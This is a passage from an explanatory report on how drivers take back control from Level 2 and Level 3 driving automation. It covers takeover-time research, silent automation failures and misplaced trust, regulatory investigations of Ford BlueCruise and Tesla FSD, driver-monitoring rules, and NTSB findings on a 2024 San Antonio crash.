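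Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies. Drivers took over in an average of 1.14 seconds in experiments that gave them 3 seconds to do so, and 3.04 seconds in those that gave them 7. Drivers tend to use some of the extra time, which makes it hard to separate how fast they can act from how fast they choose to.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest synthesis, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At the slow end, drivers had seen a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, drivers who only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds.

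Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had no device in their hands, when they were not doing a visual task, and when the request used sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. Most simulator participants know that a request is coming and may face several within an hour, whereas a car owner might go for weeks without one. Drivers may therefore be less ready to take over in daily use than in the experiments.

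Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Their analysis gave each study equal weight regardless of its size, and nearly all the studies used simulators. Martens and Zhang (2020) later pointed out in a presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that averages don't show that some people take much longer, and that collisions come from those unusual cases.

Slow cases matter more when drivers' times vary widely. In one simulator study from Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses and is common for reaction times, about 1 in 12 would take longer than 7 seconds and about 1 in 80 longer than 10. The situation in that study was not urgent, and many of these drivers would respond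 faster if it were. But allowing drivers twice the average time can still be too little for a noticeable share of them.

### Phones, traffic and sleep

A handheld phone slows a takeover because the driver has to look away from it and put it down. A hands-free call removes most of that work, though she may still be thinking about the conversation.

Moritz Körber and colleagues compared the effects of conversation and traffic in a simulator. Their younger drivers had these average takeover times, in seconds:

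| Vehicles per kilometre in each lane | No other task | Phone conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| 10 to 20 | 3.32 | 3.70 |
| 20 or more | 3.52 | 3.66 |

Going from light to heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds, while the conversation added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. In heavier traffic, a driver has more vehicles to check before deciding whether to change lanes. Older drivers showed much the same pattern and were no slower overall.

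Two other projects also found that the road situation mattered more than what the driver had been doing. Radlmayr (2020), in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, ran simulator experiments on long periods of automation and on different activities. The traffic situation affected how well drivers took over. The activities measurably changed drivers' states, but neither these changes nor those during the long drives affected take-over performance. Drivers also differed a lot in how soon they took over and how hard they braked.

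In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) studied which signals might show that a driver is ready to take back control. They measured 38 drivers' heart rate, skin conductance and blood flow in the front of the brain, and recorded how the drivers handled two kinds of hazard in a simulator. In one, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped. In the other, a crashed or stopped car blocked the left lane. Before each request to take over, drivers had a conversation, did a memory task by ear or had no other task.

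Drivers took about 15 seconds from their first input to deal with the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds to deal with the car. They also braked harder and less evenly for the pedestrian. The conversation and the memory task did not reliably change how long the manoeuvre took.

A manoeuvre ended when the driver stopped, changed lanes or got past the hazard. Stopping for a person can properly take longer than moving around a parked car, so a longer manoeuvre for one hazard is not necessarily a worse one.

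Both tasks left drivers' eyes and hands free, so their small effect does not show that phones are harmless. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, so it could not detect a delay of a few tenths of a second. Some of the body's signals were hard to interpret. Drivers had fewer bursts of skin conductance during the two tasks than when doing nothing, and they rated takeovers after the memory task as less demanding. A system that used signs of calm to measure a driver's attention could therefore give badly wrong results.

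A distracted driver is awake and can turn her attention to the road, but a sleeping driver must first hear the request and wake up. She must then cope with sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking and can last for many minutes. A 10-second budget is too short for this to pass. Radlmayr's findings do not settle how well sleeping drivers can take over, because drivers who become drowsy over a long simulated journey are still awake when the request comes.

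### Understanding the scene

Drivers need to look at the road for more than a second or two to know what is on it. Lu showed 34 people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. They judged the number of cars better after longer videos, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Drivers in takeover experiments have, on average, already begun to steer or brake by then.

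A second experiment added dangerous clips, in which a car ahead slowed to a standstill. The 32 participants had to decide whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. After watching for 9 seconds, they chose correctly in only 75 percent of the dangerous clips. The exact figure may not apply on the road, because the participants couldn't feel the car move and had no wheel in their hands. But unlike a distracted driver, they had no phone to put down and were watching from the start.

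Drivers can start to respond before they know where every nearby car is. A driver whose lane is blocked can begin to brake while she checks her mirrors. She needs to know more about the surrounding traffic before she changes lanes, so a time budget long enough for braking may be too short for a lane change.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) compared situation awareness with what it calls spare capacity, a driver's ability to handle a task minus the task's demands. An experienced driver has plenty of spare capacity on an empty road but less in dense traffic.

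In their experiment, 57 drivers each did nine takeovers in a simulator, which gave 466 usable takeovers. The car drove itself at up to 100 km/h for 30 to 60 seconds while the driver did a memory task. Seven seconds before it would have reached a collision ahead, it asked the driver to take over, and the driver had to change lanes. The researchers measured the driver's awareness and spare capacity through questionnaires and eye movements. They then used machine-learning models to test how much each of the two improved predictions of the driver's response, compared with using only age, experience and driving style.

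Situation awareness predicted drivers' first reflexes better than spare capacity did. Drivers who were more aware of the situation pressed the button to take over and looked back at the road sooner. Spare capacity was better at predicting when they first steered or braked deliberately, and how smoothly they did so. Adding spare capacity to the model reduced the typical error in predicting the hardest braking by 13 percent, while adding situation awareness made no significant difference. Neither improved predictions of the minimum time to collision.

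This fits the idea that a quick reaction and a good takeover depend on different things. It is weaker evidence about causes, because drivers rated their own capability after each takeover. Someone who had just braked violently might well conclude that she had found the takeover difficult and give herself a low rating as a result.

Drivers who spent longer looking at their side mirrors tended to take over later, and the researchers treat long mirror checks as a sign of low spare capacity. Drivers who checked their mirrors only briefly tended to be more satisfied with how they had done. A designer who rewarded quick takeovers and driver satisfaction might therefore encourage people to skip checking their mirrors.

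### The seconds after the handover

A car can remain in danger after the driver's first input. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases on real roads in which a Level 2 car was closing on the vehicle ahead when its system deactivated. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after deactivation than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after deactivation.

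Many of these drivers took over without being asked. But the same delay applies after a request, because the car keeps getting closer to the one ahead until the driver has braked enough to match its speed. The falling margin doesn't show that the driver made a mistake or that the automation would have done better.

Steering can take longer to recover than braking. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers took up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car after resuming control. They then tested whether more notice helps when there is no emergency. Sixteen people in a simulator received 5 or 50 seconds' notice and could not take over before the time was up. Half of the drives included a tablet game.

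After 50 seconds' notice, drivers controlled their speed better and showed more appropriate awareness of the situation during the first minute of manual driving. They also did better on these measures if they had not been playing the game but, oddly, kept their position in the lane less well for the first 10 seconds. That last result is hard to interpret with only 16 participants.

*Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, provides some of the best evidence from ordinary roads. Fourteen people from the Boston area each drove a Cadillac with the hands-free system Super Cruise for a month. The system turned itself off 265 times over 5,514 miles, or about once every 21 miles. Gershon and colleagues analysed the 187 cases in which Super Cruise had been on for at least 10 seconds and cameras showed the driver's eyes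 and hands.

Before the request, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78 percent of the time. Hands-free drivers took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on the wheel. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 22 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. Super Cruise continues to steer over that distance, keeping the car centred until the driver steers.

Drivers looked at the road less after the car asked them to take back control. The share of their glances directed at the road fell from 83 percent in the five seconds before the request to 68 percent in the five seconds after it. The share directed at the instruments behind the steering wheel rose from 8 to 27 percent, probably because drivers were trying to find out what the system was doing. Most had a hand on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds, but their attention to the road took about 6 seconds to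 begin recovering.

These were fairly easy takeovers. In 89 percent of them, adaptive cruise control stayed on, so the driver only had to steer. The drivers were also supposed to be watching the road, and usually were. Level 3 drivers who have been reading would probably need longer to take over, but there is little evidence from real roads, partly because carmakers have withdrawn most Level 3 systems.

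### Better requests

A takeover request should at least reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, people watching a video took over about half a second sooner when the car added either sound or vibration to a visual request, but adding both gave no further benefit. Their average times were 2.42 seconds with the visual request alone, 1.97 seconds with sound added, 1.88 seconds with vibration added, and 1.95 seconds with both.

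Radlmayr tested a display that told drivers why they had to take over and showed the system's limit. They felt safer, were more satisfied and were more willing to use the system, but they did not take over any better. Another of his designs, which let drivers monitor the road from the corner of their eye while they did something else, did not help either. A display that makes drivers feel safer without helping them take over better could encourage them to rely on the car too much.

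Getting the driver to look up before she has to act is more promising. Lu tested this with 41 people in a simulator. Twelve seconds before a pedestrian crossing, the car prompted the driver to watch the road, which Lu calls a monitoring request. If pedestrians then crossed, the car issued a takeover request 5 seconds before it would have hit them. In the comparison condition, drivers received only the takeover request.

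With the early prompt, drivers looked at the road, handled the takeover better, and reported a lower workload and more trust in the system. They had seven extra seconds to find out what was happening, and they did not have to take control if nobody crossed. Lu compared the two-stage design with a takeover request issued 5 seconds ahead, so the results do not show that it is better than a single request issued 12 seconds ahead.

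Monitoring requests work best where a car can anticipate trouble from a map, such as at crossings, junctions and the end of a permitted stretch of road. They are less useful for hazards that a map does not show, such as a tyre that has just fallen off a lorry. Some drivers may also stop looking up if they are asked to at every crossing and usually find nothing there. An experiment with a few crossings cannot test how people would behave after hundreds of requests.

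Liang and colleagues propose in their review that the car should also adapt the time budget to the driver and the situation. It would predict her takeover time and add a buffer for completing the manoeuvre:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

One experiment compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the researchers' limit. With a 4-second buffer, a car that predicted a 3-second reaction time would issue the request 7 seconds ahead. If the driver was reading in heavy traffic and the predicted reaction time was 6 seconds, the car would issue the request 10 seconds ahead.

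Predicting takeover time is the hard part. In the experiment on spare capacity, the best model was typically off by about 1.1 seconds, and it used questionnaires that drivers completed after the takeover, which no car could have in advance. A 4-second buffer could cover an error of that size most of the time, but it would protect the slowest drivers least.

The car must also detect obstacles far enough ahead. At 130 km/h, it has to recognise an obstacle from 361 metres away to give the driver 10 seconds' warning. If it detects the obstacle at 200 metres, the driver has about 5.5 seconds, even if they need longer.

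Liang and colleagues think time budgets can also be too long. They hypothesise that results improve as the budget grows, peak, and then gradually get worse as drivers take the request for a false alarm or find the wait annoying. They call for experiments to measure this curve. The evidence for the decline is mixed. One study that tried budgets of up to 60 seconds concluded that 10 seconds was acceptable, but older people in another preferred 45 seconds over 15. There seems little reason to give drivers less notice of a planned handover, such as one before a motorway exit.

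### If nobody responds

A Level 3 car needs a fallback for when the driver has fainted, fallen asleep or failed to hear the request. The usual fallback is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops where it is least likely to cause a crash.

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 driving on motorways, requires the system to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If she does not react, it must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If she still does nothing, the car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request started. It turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can take over at any time until the car stops.

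At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 361 metres in the first 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared would take another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car would stop about 19 seconds and 524 metres after the request. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires the car to issue the request early enough to stop before reaching it.

The 10 seconds are therefore the minimum time the car must normally wait for the driver before beginning the minimal-risk manoeuvre, but she is not guaranteed that long to respond. If an obstacle appears 150 metres ahead, she has about 4 seconds. The regulation requires the car to perform an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for her when a collision is imminent, and allows it to begin the minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe fault in the system or the vehicle.

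Most drivers make a first input in less than ten seconds, and Lu's participants took 7 to 12 seconds to build up their picture of the traffic. But some drivers need 40 seconds to steer steadily, so someone who takes control in the ninth second may have responded in time and still drive poorly for the next half-minute.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle, especially at night or just beyond a bend. Moving to the hard shoulder is usually safer, but the car must change lanes while something may be wrong with it.

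## When the driver has to notice the problem alone

In a silent failure, the automation makes an error without warning, so the driver has no takeover request to alert her. She must notice the hazard herself, decide that the car will not deal with it, and then steer or brake in the time left.

A Level 2 driver approaching a stopped lorry has to decide whether to brake or wait for the car to do it. The driver of an ordinary car doesn't face this decision, because she knows that nobody else will brake. The Level 2 driver has probably seen her car slow down for hundreds of vehicles, and each time she was right to wait. For the first few seconds, she can't tell a car that has not detected the lorry from one that is about to brake.

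In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) say that a silent failure can occur when the system malfunctions, reaches a limit that it cannot recognise, or misclassifies something on the road. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) use the term only for malfunctions. They call it a system limitation when the car meets something listed in its manual as undetectable, though a driver who has forgotten that part of the manual is no better prepared for this than for a malfunction.

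### A race between evidence and time

A driver who intervenes at the first hint of danger will often interrupt a car that was about to brake by itself. If she waits until she is certain, she may no longer have room to stop.

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, turned this problem into a mathematical model of braking. It starts from looming, the growth of the image of the car ahead as the gap closes. The image's rate of growth divided by its size is roughly one over the time to collision, so a car 5 seconds from impact has a looming value of 0.2 per second. The driver compares what she sees with what she expects, and the difference builds up as evidence:

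change in evidence per second = k × (observed looming − expected looming) − m + random noise

She brakes when the total reaches 1. The number k sets how heavily each mismatch counts, and m stands for everything else that affects the decision.

Automation could delay braking in this model in two ways. A driver who expects the car to brake may discount some of the looming. If she sees a value of 0.2 but thinks a working system would allow 0.15 at that point, only 0.05 counts as evidence. Supervising the system may also have made her less alert, which lowers k.

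In a test of the model, 49 people followed a van at 100 km/h in a moving simulator. They first used ordinary cruise control and then adaptive cruise control, which silently failed on two of the six occasions when the van slowed. They braked significantly later in these failures than with ordinary cruise control, but were quicker at the second failure than at the first.

The fitted values give a rough idea of how much harder the driver must brake when she reacts later. Suppose the van is 2.5 seconds ahead, or 69 metres, and brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared. If the driver does nothing, she hits it after 6.3 seconds. With the k fitted to ordinary cruise control (4.8), and ignoring noise, she brakes after about 2.8 seconds and needs an average deceleration of 3.8 metres per second squared to avoid the van. With the lower k fitted to the failures (1.6), she brakes after about 4.5 seconds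 and needs an average of 6.9, which is close to an emergency stop.

The experiment did not settle which explanation is right. The version with lower alertness fitted the braking times slightly better, but it needed an extra adjustable parameter. It also predicted that the delay would shrink when the van braked harder, which the data did not reliably show. The drivers' accounts favour the explanation based on expectation. Of the 49 drivers, 27 said they were first alarmed by the car not handling the situation as they had expected, while nine never noticed a failure.

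Extra time to take over helps only partly, because drivers spend much of it waiting. Mole and colleagues had 20 people supervise a simulated car that began to drift out of its lane on a bend, either quickly or slowly. For each extra second before the car would leave the lane, drivers waited about 0.64 seconds longer and kept only 0.36 seconds as extra margin. They typically took over with about 1 second left when they had 2 seconds available, and with about 2 seconds left when they had 5.

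These drivers almost always stayed on the road, but they knew that every trial would include a failure. Mole and colleagues estimated that if surprise slowed drivers by 1 second, the car would leave its lane in more than 75 percent of failures where it stopped turning partway through a typical bend on a rural road or motorway. Each driver's responses also varied more from trial to trial than average responses did between drivers, so choosing good drivers would not remove the risk.

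### Watching the road and still crashing

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known evidence on expectation. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving each supervised a car for half an hour. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about 3 seconds before the participant's car would reach it. Participants could have glimpsed the object more than ten seconds ahead, before the car in front hid it again.

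In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise, and their car braked automatically for the inflatable car. Eleven of them looked away for more than 8 seconds at least once during the drive, and one was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. Only one person steered before the car braked.

The other 76 drove a car that would not brake for the object. They had much more help in staying attentive, with reminders whenever they looked away too much:

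| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Written manual stressing the duty to supervise | Eyes on the road | 5 |
| 30 | Classroom training on what the car could not detect | Eyes on the road | 7 |
| 30 | The same classroom training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 9 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Most of the drivers who crashed in the hands-on group had their hands on the wheel. Experiencing an earlier failure did not reliably prevent crashes either. The 16 drivers in the first row had all had the car drift into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of them had let it drift.

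Many of those who crashed said they had trusted the car. One explained, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act." On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object.

Pipkorn and colleagues reanalysed the videos of these 76 drivers and timed their reactions. Drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same point, a little over 7 seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust drivers began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel.

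The timing is good evidence that expectation matters separately from attention, because both groups had noticed that something was happening but one waited longer to act. All 21 crashes were among the 46 high-trust drivers, and Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95 percent of those who crashed had expected the car to act, despite instructions to the contrary.

Attention still mattered, since the drivers who crashed had looked at the road less just before the object first came into view, and most of them had been less attentive throughout the drive. Trust alone also cannot explain who crashed, because 25 of the high-trust drivers avoided the object.

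People may also have rated their trust higher because they had just crashed while relying on the car. Being on a closed track with test staff on board could have encouraged them to wait, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Nobody drove the same route manually for comparison. The 28 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen on a public road, but it does show that drivers can look at a hazard without responding to it.

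### Support and challenges from other experiments

A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, fits this account. Drivers responded to hazards significantly later with hands-off automation than in manual driving, and with less time left before a collision. Automation had no consistent effect on when they first looked at the hazards.

The claim that hands on the wheel do not help is less certain. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands back on the wheel. More of them then corrected a drift out of the lane that happened without warning. Hands on the wheel may help more with a steering error, which a driver can feel and resist by reflex, than with an obstacle that the driver expects the car to avoid. Sharing the steering also led to faster reactions in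 the motorcyclist experiment by George and colleagues, where the failure was a swerve.

If the driver's false expectation is the problem, the car could display what it has detected. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Awareness to Intent* with 48 drivers in a simulator, each of whom met up to six silent failures. One group saw boxes projected around every detected object, so a pedestrian without a box was one the system had missed. Another group saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

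Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, even though they had practised with a silent failure beforehand. They did worse at night and when something initially hid the hazard, such as a parked car in front of a pedestrian. The boxes alone improved drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness. Displays with the planned path raised trust instead, by 16 to 21 points on a scale where ratings ran from 0 to 91.

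None of the displays had a reliable direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues found an indirect statistical link between the displays and takeovers through situation awareness, but people rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. Extra trust is also of doubtful benefit when the driver needs to take over to avoid hitting someone.

### Wrong beliefs about the car

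The drivers in Victor and colleagues' study had heard about the car's limits and still expected too much of it. Ordinary buyers may never learn those limits. Ford found such misunderstandings while developing BlueCruise, according to confidential company documents described in The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (February 2026).

In 2018 Ford had more than 40 people try General Motors' Super Cruise on a Michigan highway. If the steering fails and the car leaves its lane, the driver has to bring it back. A quarter of the participants thought the system would do this. When a flashing green light signalled them to take the wheel, 80 percent missed it, though they noticed later warnings.

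A year later, Ford tested its own unfinished system in California. This time 60 percent of participants wrongly believed the car would return to its lane by itself, and more than half failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control. In a staged event that required them to take over, 10 percent did not respond to the first warnings.

Ford replied that it improved the graphics and messages before the 2021 launch. It said nearly all novices understood the critical features after one session, and that it has since found no signs of confusion in customer feedback or its own research. General Motors said the 2018 results do not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving.

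The old figures come from drivers' first encounters with two early systems, so they cannot show how many BlueCruise owners are confused today. Ford's answer is also incomplete, because the test-track drivers had been trained too, and some who understood a limit in the classroom still expected the car to act half an hour into a smooth drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has received more than 2,000 reports of problems with Ford's driver assistance and is investigating it after two fatal crashes. Ford says about three dozen of those reports involved crashes, nine of them with hands-free BlueCruise.

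Drivers can also be wrong about which functions are on, a mistake researchers call mode confusion. Some Tesla owners interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* switched the automation off by accident. One found this hard to avoid when moving the wheel to prove that their hands were on it. A driver who doesn't notice that the automation is off may keep supervising the car instead of steering it.

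A crash near Toledo, Ohio, in May 2025 may be a case of mode confusion. A Ford engineer and her husband were in their new pickup when it sped up on an exit ramp, hit a guardrail and rolled over. She told Ford that her husband had tried to switch BlueCruise off and could not, and he blamed a cruise-control malfunction. The Wall Street Journal reports that Ford, citing its own reading of the truck's data, says neither BlueCruise nor cruise control was active in the last 20 seconds before the crash and that the husband had pressed the accelerator all the way down. NHTSA declined to comment on the crash while its investigation continues.

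### Warnings that come too late

A warning does little good if it comes too late for the driver to act. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras, which sun glare, fog and dust can blind. The car is supposed to detect that its cameras are impaired and alert the driver. NHTSA began investigating this function in October 2024, after a Model Y using the system struck and killed a pedestrian.

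In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, the agency's last step before closing an investigation or seeking a recall. The agency's document, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, describes crashes in which the system did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". In these crashes, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

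Drivers in takeover experiments took an average of about 2.7 seconds to make their first input, so an alert one second before impact is hardly better than no alert. An attentive driver can see the fog but cannot tell whether the cameras are still working well in it, and if the car keeps driving smoothly, she has reason to think they are.

Jalopnik counts nine crashes, and reports that a software update Tesla made after the pedestrian's death would have affected only three of them. NHTSA suspects there were more, because gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to identify crashes with the system on. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* adds that the regulator is examining whether drivers get the alert early enough to respond. An engineering analysis is not a finding that the cars are defective, and nine crashes are little evidence of how often the warning fails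 across millions of cars.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests for information, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). Some concern a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Distracted drivers respond sooner to a visual request when it comes with a sound. NHTSA also listed 15 marketing statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asked whether they implied more automation than the cars have. Such statements could shape what drivers expect before they first use the car.

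### When the driver overrides the car

A person's input can also cause the opposite error by overriding automation that might have coped. This may have happened in the Texas crash of June 2026, when the driver, who said he had passed out, overrode Full Self-Driving by fully pressing the accelerator. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating the crash, Engadget reports.

The finding rules out the possibility that the software drove into a house while the car's owner was unconscious. It doesn't show why he pressed the pedal, or what the software would have done if he hadn't. Drowsy people can confuse the pedals. The participant who fell asleep on the Swedish test track pressed the accelerator when the staff asked for the brake, though the car had already stopped.

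Carmakers let drivers override the system to correct its mistakes. If a car didn't respond to a fully pressed accelerator, a driver trying to get out of the way of a lorry might be trapped. But if the car always responds to the pedal, it will also accelerate when the driver's foot slips or goes limp on it. To tell these cases apart, the car would need to detect whether the driver is awake and means to accelerate.

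If the Texas driver was conscious, he was driving, whatever he believed the car was doing. If he had passed out, it is harder to say who was driving, because his foot set the speed but he did not choose to press the pedal, and the car carried out a command that nobody meant to give. An override record shows where a command came from, but this does not always establish who was acting.

In a silent failure, by contrast, the driver may do nothing because she believes the car is driving. Victor and colleagues compare this to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. At Level 2 she has the role of driver throughout, so by that standard she was driving when the car hit the rubbish bag. But neither she nor the car was responding to the bag, because the car had not detected it and she thought it had.

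Unlike the driver on her phone, this driver kept her eyes on the road, so her responsibility cannot come from a decision to look away. She had a real chance to prevent the collision, since 55 of the 76 drivers prevented it. Her mistake was a false belief about the car, but she had reason to hold it because the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour.

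## How cars check that the driver is paying attention

A driver who has looked away has little chance of catching a silent failure, so Level 2 cars usually have a driver monitoring system. Its sensors and software use outward signs, such as a hand on the wheel or the direction of her eyes, to estimate whether she is paying attention. If she seems not to be, the car warns her, and it may slow down if she ignores the warnings.

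These judgements can be badly wrong. In two fatal crashes in 2024, Fords running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. In both cars, the monitoring system had rated the driver attentive throughout the five seconds before impact.

### Hands, head and eyes

The simplest systems measure the turning force that the driver's hands put on the steering wheel. A relaxed hand may exert too little force to register, and a driver can exert enough without looking up. On the trip that ended in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the sensor detected force from the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, according to the NTSB. A touch-sensitive rim can detect a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, which avoids some needless reminders, but it doesn't show where the driver is looking either.

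Cameras come closer to measuring the driver's attention. The software finds the driver's face in the image and estimates which way her head is pointing. If her eyes are clearly visible, it also estimates the direction of her gaze. Head position alone can mislead, because people often glance down without moving their heads. Some systems also measure how far her eyelids have closed and for how long, to help detect drowsiness.

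The software then sorts the driver's gaze into zones. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E these include the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells, and only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. The camera's estimate of gaze direction can be off by up to 4.1 degrees. That is an error of about 6.6 cm at the bottom of the windscreen, enough to confuse the road with the top of the dashboard.

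Ford's camera does not check for drowsiness or impairment. A separate feature infers drowsiness from how the driver steers, so it works only when they are steering. A determined driver can defeat any of these methods.

### Two rules for the timer

Drivers have to look at mirrors and instruments, so a monitoring system must decide how much looking away is too much. The Mach-E in the two crashes used this procedure while BlueCruise was on:

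1. Start a timer when the driver looks away from the windscreen.
2. If she looks back for at least 0.2 seconds, set the timer to zero.
3. If the timer reaches 5 seconds, show a warning and sound a chime. If she is looking at the instruments, show the warning there first and add the chime 3 seconds later.
4. If she still does not look up, sound a continuous alarm and add a warning that she can feel.
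5. If that fails too, brake to about 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if the lane lines are not visible.

Other systems add a lockout. The version of Autopilot in the IIHS field study stopped the car, and the driver could not switch the system back on for the rest of the trip.

The weakness is in step 2, because a driver can spend most of her time looking away and never let the timer reach 5 seconds. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, also expects a monitoring system to add up short glances:

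1. Count all the time that the driver has spent looking away during the past 30 seconds.
2. If she looks at the road for 2 seconds without a break, set the count to zero.
3. If the count reaches 10 seconds, warn her.

Euro NCAP applies this alongside a limit of 3 seconds for any single glance.

### The San Antonio crash

On February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston from San Antonio. About half an hour into the drive, he was following directions on the central screen to a charging station, with Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system on. At 9:48 p.m. his Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither the car nor its driver had braked or steered. The Honda overturned and its driver died.

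The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication. The road was straight and lit, traffic was sparse, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid it shortly before. The Ford was going too fast for its cruise control to respond to a stationary vehicle, and its automatic emergency braking did not detect a hazard.

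The car had warned its driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Each warning meant he had been looking away for at least 5 seconds. This table shows the glances that the monitoring system then recorded. Both counts start at zero when the recording begins.

| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Distance from the Honda at the start | Timer that resets, at the end | Total time looking away |
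|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 167 m | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 107 m | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 40 m | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m | 0 | 4.0 s |

He looked at the road for only 1 of the last 5 seconds. Elsewhere, the NTSB's report gives the figure as no more than 0.4 seconds. Each glance up reset Ford's timer, so the car gave no further warning, and the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

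Four seconds of looking away would not have triggered Euro NCAP's 10-second rule either. But if he never looked at the road for 2 seconds straight between the two warnings, the count of his time looking away would have reached 10 seconds by the second warning, when he was still about 267 metres from the Honda. Ford's system also warned him then, but required only a brief glance in response. None of his last three glances would have reset the count under the Euro NCAP rule.

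It is uncertain whether that rule would have produced another warning. The detailed recording does not cover the 3 seconds after the second warning, and if he looked at the road for 2 of those seconds, the count would have restarted. The 3-second limit on single glances would more certainly have made a difference, because it would have brought each warning forward by at least 2 seconds.

The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That estimate seems to include all of the long glance that led to the first warning, although most of that glance happened before those 30 seconds. Counting only the time within the 30 seconds gives about 10 to 13 seconds, plus any glances the car did not record.

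A glance of 0.4 seconds gives a driver very little time to notice a stationary car, especially on a quiet motorway where drivers don't expect one. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people could spot an obvious hazard in less than half a second of video when half of the scenes contained one, but missed 57 percent of the hazards when only 1 percent of scenes did. In a simulator study it also cites, drivers who had looked at something inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds then took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard. The driver in San Antonio had only 1.6 seconds left when he glanced up the second time.

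The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may have believed this, since he had repeatedly looked up.

### The Philadelphia crash

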